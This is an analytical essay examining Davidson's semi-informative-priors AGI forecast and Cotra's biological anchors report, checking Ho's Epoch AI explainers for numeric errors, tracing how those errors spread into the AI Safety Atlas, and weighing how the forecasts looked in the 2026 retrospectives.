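Defining trials by something other than time does affect the result. A year in which the number of AI researchers grows quickly might count for more than one in which it grows slowly. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would take. If every researcher-year had the same chance of success, a fast-growing field would have most of its chances within about 20 years, and he didn't think anyone knew enough to predict that.

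To set the first-trial probability, he assumed that the calendar-year forecast would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. Judging by published papers, AI had grown by about 11% a year, so a calendar year contains about two and a half times as many 1% increases as in an ordinary field. The 64 years of failure therefore count as about 159 years, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. Putting these into the formula with *X* at 300 gives 40/498, or 8%. Faster growth adds both past failures and future attempts, but when the first-trial probability is low, the future attempts matter more.

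A compute trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. A tenfold increase contains about 231 trials. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold by 2036, and he considered spending of $100 million to $100 billion on the largest training run, up from about $4.6 million in 2020. These assumptions give 770 to 1,470 trials in the 16 years from 2020 to 2036, compared with about 4,100 in the previous 64 years.

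These totals mean little without knowing how much each trial is worth, because Davidson could have used increases of 0.1% and had ten times as many trials. He estimated the value of a trial by comparing research with computation. In about the time it took total researcher-years to double, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for one image-recognition task by a factor of 44, or between five and six halvings. So he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. This gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 with low spending and 13% with high spending.

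The central estimate of 15% also relies on three other methods, which use biological comparisons like Cotra's. Two of them start counting failures only when developers first used about 10²¹ FLOP on a system, roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks. They disregard almost all the failures since 1956, on the view that nobody had enough computation to succeed. Much of the difference between 10% and 15% comes from this late start, not just from rapid growth in compute. Ho skips the conversion between trial definitions and refers readers to the report, which keeps the explainer short but means readers can't reconstruct the 15% from it.

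### The combined forecast and the extensions

Weighting the forecasts of 4%, 8% and 15% equally would give 9%. Davidson instead gave each trial definition an initial weight of 30% and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights according to how well each version had predicted the failure to build AGI so far, and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Pessimistic inputs throughout give 1% for 2036, and optimistic ones give 18%.

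Reweighting the versions is one of the three extensions that Ho lists, and it can have odd effects. Suppose someone in 1956 gave AGI a 20% chance of being impossible and otherwise trusted Laplace's rule. By 2020 they would be over 90% sure it was impossible, because the rule had made success by then very likely, and their forecast for 2036 would be under 2%. If they replaced the rule's 50% chance of success in the first year with 1%, the lack of success by 2020 would be weaker evidence of impossibility, and the forecast would rise to 6.3% despite the more pessimistic start. Davidson used this example against Laplace's rule in his discussion with Sempere. It deserved a place in the explainer, which gives the extension one line.

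The extension that allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible has a modest effect at the preferred settings. Starting with a 20% chance that it is impossible lowers the calendar-year forecast from 4.2% to 3.2%.

In the remaining extension, AGI requires several independent achievements, such as good vision, planning and language. Success in the first few years is then very unlikely, since researchers would have to complete all of them in that time. Davidson compared models with the same chance of AGI within the first century, so lowering the probability for the early years raised it for later ones. The 2036 forecast rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred.

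### The argument over constant chances

That extension became important when a LessWrong commenter attacked the explainer. The commenter thought it was not "remotely sane" to treat AGI as a series of trials with the same chance of success each time, and called any conclusions from such a model worthless. The model would mean that each failure left researchers no closer to AGI. Real inventions start with essentially no chance of success, become possible as people assemble the prerequisites, and are eventually almost inevitable.

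Another commenter replied that many respectable models of innovation work like a lottery, citing Thomas Edison's search for a light bulb filament. Edison tried thousands of plant materials, each about as likely to work as the last. The critic answered that this search was only the last stage of a much longer history. Thousands of ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light. By Edison's time there were already dozens of working designs, and the first patent was about 40 years old.

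The critic is right about the light bulb. Edison's search shows that a constant chance of success can describe people testing a list of candidates when everything else is ready, but the model covers the whole effort since 1956. In Davidson's terms, however, the objection is largely about the start-time. If AGI was out of reach until recently, the early failures are weak evidence of how hard it is now, and leaving them out raises the forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast from 9% to 12%. The objection lowers the forecast only if important prerequisites were still missing in 2020.

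Ho asked the critic whether the problem was treating AGI as a series of trials at all, or giving each trial the same chance of success. Ho saw nothing very wrong with the trials and had more sympathy with the complaint about constant chances, but noted that Davidson had relaxed that assumption in the extensions. Ho also cited Appendix 12 of the report, where Davidson argues that the assumption makes little difference. Davidson treats the model there as a curve showing how much total effort AGI might take, and asks how much the result could change if the curve had a different shape but reflected the same beliefs about AGI's difficulty and the significance of past failures. He thought the forecast for 2036 would change by less than a factor of two. He also simulated a model where researchers must complete several steps in order. Its yearly chance of success began much lower than the simple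 model's, but came within a factor of two of it after about 50 years.

This is a good answer to the claim that the 8% depends on constant chances, though Davidson admits that the argument is not conclusive and that he tested only a few alternatives. But it doesn't show that 8% is a good forecast. If the shape of the curve hardly matters, the result depends more on the first-trial probability, which the critic also rejected, doubting that AGI had a clear-cut "first trial". The critic accepted a series of trials as a reasonable abstraction, so the remaining disagreement was mostly about whether anyone could give those trials a meaningful probability.

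The step-by-step models also agree with the simple one because they include no information about how many steps remain, an omission the critic would hardly accept. They allow for the possibility that researchers in 2020 needed only one more. Davidson left out such evidence on purpose because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust with what they knew about AI. The adjustment can be large. In one of his examples, Laplace's 20% for 2036 falls to 0.8% if three independent achievements are still missing after 64 years of trying. Even assuming only that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025 cuts his central estimate from 8% to 4.6%.

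## Checking the explainers against the reports, and how both have aged

A reader can check an explainer like Ho's with little more than the original report and a calculator, by tracing each number to where Cotra or Davidson gives it, recalculating it from its inputs, and comparing it with the explainer's other numbers. Most of Ho's figures pass these checks. Laplace's rule does give 91% for AI's first ten years, a probability of 1/100 with ten virtual successes does fall to 1/110 after 100 failures, and PaLM's training run was about 17 orders of magnitude smaller than the evolution anchor's requirement. Most of the exceptions are minor, but one would badly mislead anyone using Davidson's model.

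### An output in place of an input

In the explainer on Epoch AI's site, Ho writes that Davidson settled on a first-trial probability of 4%. Davidson's figure was 1/300, or about 0.33%, from which the model produces a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Ho has given the model's output in place of its input, so the number is 12 times too high.

A reader could discover this without opening the report. If the first-trial probability were 4%, or 1/25, the chance of AGI by 2036 after 64 failed years would be 16/(25 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/104, or 15%. Ho's table gives a central estimate of 4% for calendar-year trials, and 9% at the high end. The table also has a central estimate of 15%, but it is for compute trials, so the match doesn't support a first-trial probability of 4%. A value of 1/25 would also have given researchers a 73% chance of building AGI by the end of 2020, and Davidson thought anything above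 1/50 was hard to justify. Ho closes by encouraging readers to make their own forecasts with the framework, and the first-trial probability is the input that affects those forecasts most.

Ho also says Davidson gave each trial definition a third of the weight, which would produce 9%, not the explainer's headline 8%. This description leaves out the 10% that Davidson reserved for AGI being impossible. With 30% on each definition, the result is 8.1% before any adjustment for the failures so far. Davidson did split the other 90% equally, so this is more an omission than a mistake.

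On Epoch's page, the headings of the final table should read "AGI" instead of "TAI". The figures below them are 6% before 2030, 11% before 2050 and 20% before 2100. Ho's other explainer has a table with the same headings and 47% for 2050, so a reader comparing the two would think Cotra and Davidson had given very different answers to the same question. Ho read Davidson's values off a graph with a digitising tool (disclosed in a footnote), so they may not match the report exactly.

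Some differences don't show that Ho was wrong. For the low calendar-year estimate, Davidson's summary table has 1% and Ho has 1.5%, but a first-trial probability of 1/1000 gives 16/1079, or about 1.5%. For the high compute estimate, Davidson's summary has 22% and Ho has 25%. The 25% may be a slip, since that figure appears elsewhere in the same table, or Ho may have used a different version of the estimate.

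### Cotra's weights and medians

The explainer of Cotra's report on Epoch AI's site gives the short, medium and long horizons weights of 15%, 30% and 20%, but Cotra's were 20%, 30% and 15%. She gave the long horizon less weight than the short one because she thought hypotheses requiring more compute fitted the evidence as a whole less well, so the swap reverses one of her judgements. Checking the total doesn't reveal the error, because the three weights add up to 65% in either order. The error has little effect, since moving 5% of the weight between anchors can't change the probability for any year by more than five percentage points, and Ho's final probabilities match Cotra's anyway.

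It's less clear whether Ho made a mistake with the medians. Ho gives 10³² FLOP for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one, while Cotra gives 10³¹ and 10³⁸. In Cotra's affordability model, a tenfold difference moves the short-horizon date by about three years and the long-horizon date by about seven. In his 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reduces Cotra's formula to about 10³⁰ FLOP multiplied by the horizon in seconds. The midpoints of her three ranges are roughly 32 seconds, 32,000 seconds and 32 million seconds, which gives 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷. Cotra and Ho both give the middle value. The other two lie halfway between their figures on a logarithmic scale, so Cotra and Ho may have rounded in opposite directions.

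Cotra's own figures for the short horizon are slightly inconsistent. She allowed for algorithms to improve by two orders of magnitude, but her requirement falls only from 10³¹ to 3 × 10²⁹. A starting point of 3 × 10³¹ would make the figures consistent.

Ho's figure for the lifetime anchor, about 10²⁷ FLOP, is right, but he explains it incorrectly. He writes that it comes from plugging in the brain's processing speed. That speed gives only 10²⁴, the starting figure in Alexander's essay and in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), a LessWrong post. The 10²⁷ already includes Cotra's thousandfold allowance for the inefficiency of AI systems. Ho then gives the inefficiency of human designs as a reason why 10²⁷ is too low, so a reader would think the allowance had not yet been made.

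He also gets a date wrong in describing the study behind Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. The study measured a 44-fold gain from 2012 to 2019, but Ho ends the period in 2018. The error matters little, since it only shortens the implied halving time for the computation needed from 15 or 16 months to 13. More importantly, Ho reports both the 44-fold gain and Cotra's much slower assumption, a halving every two to three and a half years, without explaining the gap. Her reason was that researchers can work directly on a well-defined benchmark but not on a transformative task that no model can do yet. Her slower rate turned out to be the assumption that did most to make the forecast wrong.

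### How the figures spread

The AI Safety Atlas is an online textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. Its appendix on Cotra's model, *1.A4 Forecasting*, reuses Ho's diagrams and many of his sentences, and credits him. It also has the swapped weights and keeps the phrase "at the time of writing (May 2022)", which refers to when Ho was writing.

| | Cotra | Ho | CeSIA | Alexander, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
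| Weights for short, medium and long horizons | 20%, 30%, 15% | 15%, 30%, 20% | 15%, 30%, 20% | 20%, 30%, 15% |
| Lifetime anchor before adjustment (FLOP) | 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ |
| Short horizon (FLOP) | 10³¹ | 10³² | 10³² | 10³⁰ |
| Medium horizon (FLOP) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10³⁴ | 10³³ |
| Long horizon (FLOP) | 10³⁸ | 10³⁷ | 10³⁷ | 10³⁶ |
| Genome anchor (FLOP) | 3 × 10³³ | 10³³ | 10³³ | 10³³ |

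(Alexander's horizon figures are lower because they correspond to the bottom of each range.)

CeSIA did add a calculation for the lifetime anchor, which shows the problem with 10²⁷. It assumes that each of the brain's 86 billion neurons performs 1,000 operations a second. There are 31.5 million seconds in a year, so the whole brain performs about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations a year and about 10²³ in 32 years. Even over 80 years, the total is only 2 × 10²³. The passage then continues with Ho's sentence about 10²⁷ FLOP as if it followed from the calculation, although that figure is 10,000 times the 32-year total.

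A student who doubted the weights in the Atlas and followed the citation to Ho would find the same numbers there and might take this as confirmation, but they match because the Atlas copied them from Ho. Alexander's essay and the table in Hobbhahn (2022), *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, are better checks. The table has Cotra's weights in the right order. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thanked Ho for feedback on that post.

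These errors are still on Epoch's pages, although Cotra and Davidson each gave Ho detailed feedback. Someone who has spent a year or more on a model is good at noticing when a summary misunderstands it, and Ho's explanations of how the models work are mostly sound. Wrong numbers are more likely to be caught by a stranger who looks up each one than by an author who already knows what the sentence is supposed to say. These ones also look familiar, because the 4% is a real result from Davidson's report and 15, 30 and 20 are Cotra's weights in the wrong order. Ho may also have made his last changes after receiving the feedback.

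### Cotra's new median

Cotra moved her median for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040 on 2 August 2022, eight weeks after Ho's explainer of her report appeared. She also raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

Her most important reason was a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then help automate the rest. This also made short training horizons more plausible. She had expected that training a model to learn new skills efficiently would require long horizons, but a model that speeds up AI research might not need that ability. She gave more weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain could produce TAI.

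She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten. Under her affordability trends, correcting this brings the short- and medium-horizon dates forward by only three or four years. DeepMind's Chinchilla study, by contrast, pointed towards later dates. It suggested that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, rather than to that number raised to the power of 0.8, so a brain-sized model would need more data than she had assumed.

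Most of these changes are easy to place on Ho's diagrams, which have boxes for horizon length, training data and the price of compute. The biggest change, a new definition of TAI, is harder to place because it changes what the model is supposed to forecast. Ho guessed in a footnote that the exact definition mattered less than the anchors, and that Cotra would probably have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition. He was right that the anchors could stay, but the new definition changed how much weight they deserved.

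The news spread in the compressed form Cotra had worried about when she posted the draft. The next day, Stein-Perlman (2022) linked to the update on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A commenter suggested adding "median" or the roughly 15% chance by 2030 to the title, so that nobody would conclude that things were fine until 2040.

### The retrospectives of 2026

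Alexander returned to the report in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), which concludes that Cotra was broadly right about how fast spending would rise and the price of compute would fall, but far too cautious about algorithms. He uses John Crox's 2025 comparison of real trends with the assumptions in Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. The forecasts assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch's data showed them becoming three times as efficient each year. With growth in hardware and spending included, "effective compute" grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold, a gap that compounds to more than 200-fold in five years. When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, its median for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

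Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source measured progress on an old image-recognition task. Alexander argues that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more room to improve, and that the most advanced AI models are in that category. In 2022, Hobbhahn had already assumed faster progress. His best guess was that efficiency doubled every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and his median was 2036. He also criticised Cotra's model for treating the rate as a single number. A range would have made the forecast more uncertain and given early dates a higher probability.

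Alexander had tried a faster rate of algorithmic progress in 2022, when he put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet. But he also slowed the fall in compute prices, lowered economic growth and cut the spending limit to a tenth, and the median moved later, from 2052 to about 2065. He would have learned more by changing one input at a time, because the combined result doesn't show how much the median depended on algorithms.

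His defence of the anchors is less convincing. He argues that the extreme ones cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible anchor would barely change the forecast. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply posted on LessWrong on 15 February 2026, compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of an alien landing. The middle of that forecast might look sensible, but it deserves little trust because the same judgement produced the extremes. The critic accepts that multiplying rough guesses can work well. Five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, typically give a result within a factor of about five. But this fails if one guess has no connection to the answer, and the critic thinks the computation performed by nematodes is such a guess.

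The critic is right that cancelling errors are no evidence for the anchors. The rerun is some evidence for the other half of the model, which compares a requirement with what people can afford. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Crox replaced the inputs with the benefit of hindsight, and Alexander tests the resulting date against what people now expect, which is also a forecast.

Alexander and the critic also disagree about test-time compute, the computation a model performs when it answers a question. Alexander treats its growth since 2024 as a modest change in something Cotra wasn't measuring. The critic thinks it explains much of the recent speed-up, and notes that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter answered that the gain was worth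 about two years of progress but couldn't continue for long, because running the models soon costs more than hiring people. Even if the commenter is right, those two years of progress came from something outside Cotra's formula, which counts only training. This supports Yudkowsky's warning about new methods, though it is far from the complete change of approach he had in mind.

### What is out of date and what isn't

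The forecasters' dates have moved a long way. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It is narrower than TAI or AGI, so the date isn't a direct replacement for 2050, but nothing in Ho's explainer suggests that anyone might expect it so soon.

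Kokotajlo's use of Cotra's model is a good guide to which parts have lasted. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, he threw out the biological anchors and used his own estimate of how much compute AGI would need. This amounts to replacing the contents of the left side of Ho's main diagram and keeping the comparison with the right. The critic is unsure how to judge Cotra's contribution, since estimating the requirement is the hard part and, in the critic's view, she got it seriously wrong.

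Ho's definitions have lasted too, and the definition of effective horizon can help readers spot a flaw in an argument in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Alexander rules out the shortest horizon because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's effective horizon concerns feedback during training. A model trained with very quick feedback may still be able to do long tasks, so the fact that AI systems can do tasks that take seconds but aren't yet TAI doesn't rule out training TAI with a short horizon.

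Davidson's 8% has aged differently. He deliberately left out evidence about how capable AI systems were, so rapid progress since 2020 doesn't refute it, though it gives readers a strong reason to move away from it. His method also lowers the estimate with each year that passes without AGI. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one trial per calendar year, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/379, or 4.2%, at the end of 2020. If 2026 ends without AGI, it will be 10/379, or 2.6%, because six of the 16 trials will have failed. Readers can update the estimate themselves only if they have the right first-trial probability.

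Both explainers on Epoch's site still have their 2022 figures, with no notice that these are old. Neither the explainers nor the Atlas appendix mentions Cotra's move to 2040. Hobbhahn handled this better by adding a two-sentence note near the top of his post. In the note, dated December 2023, he says he now thinks even his most aggressive forecast was too slow, and that his median is 2030 or earlier.
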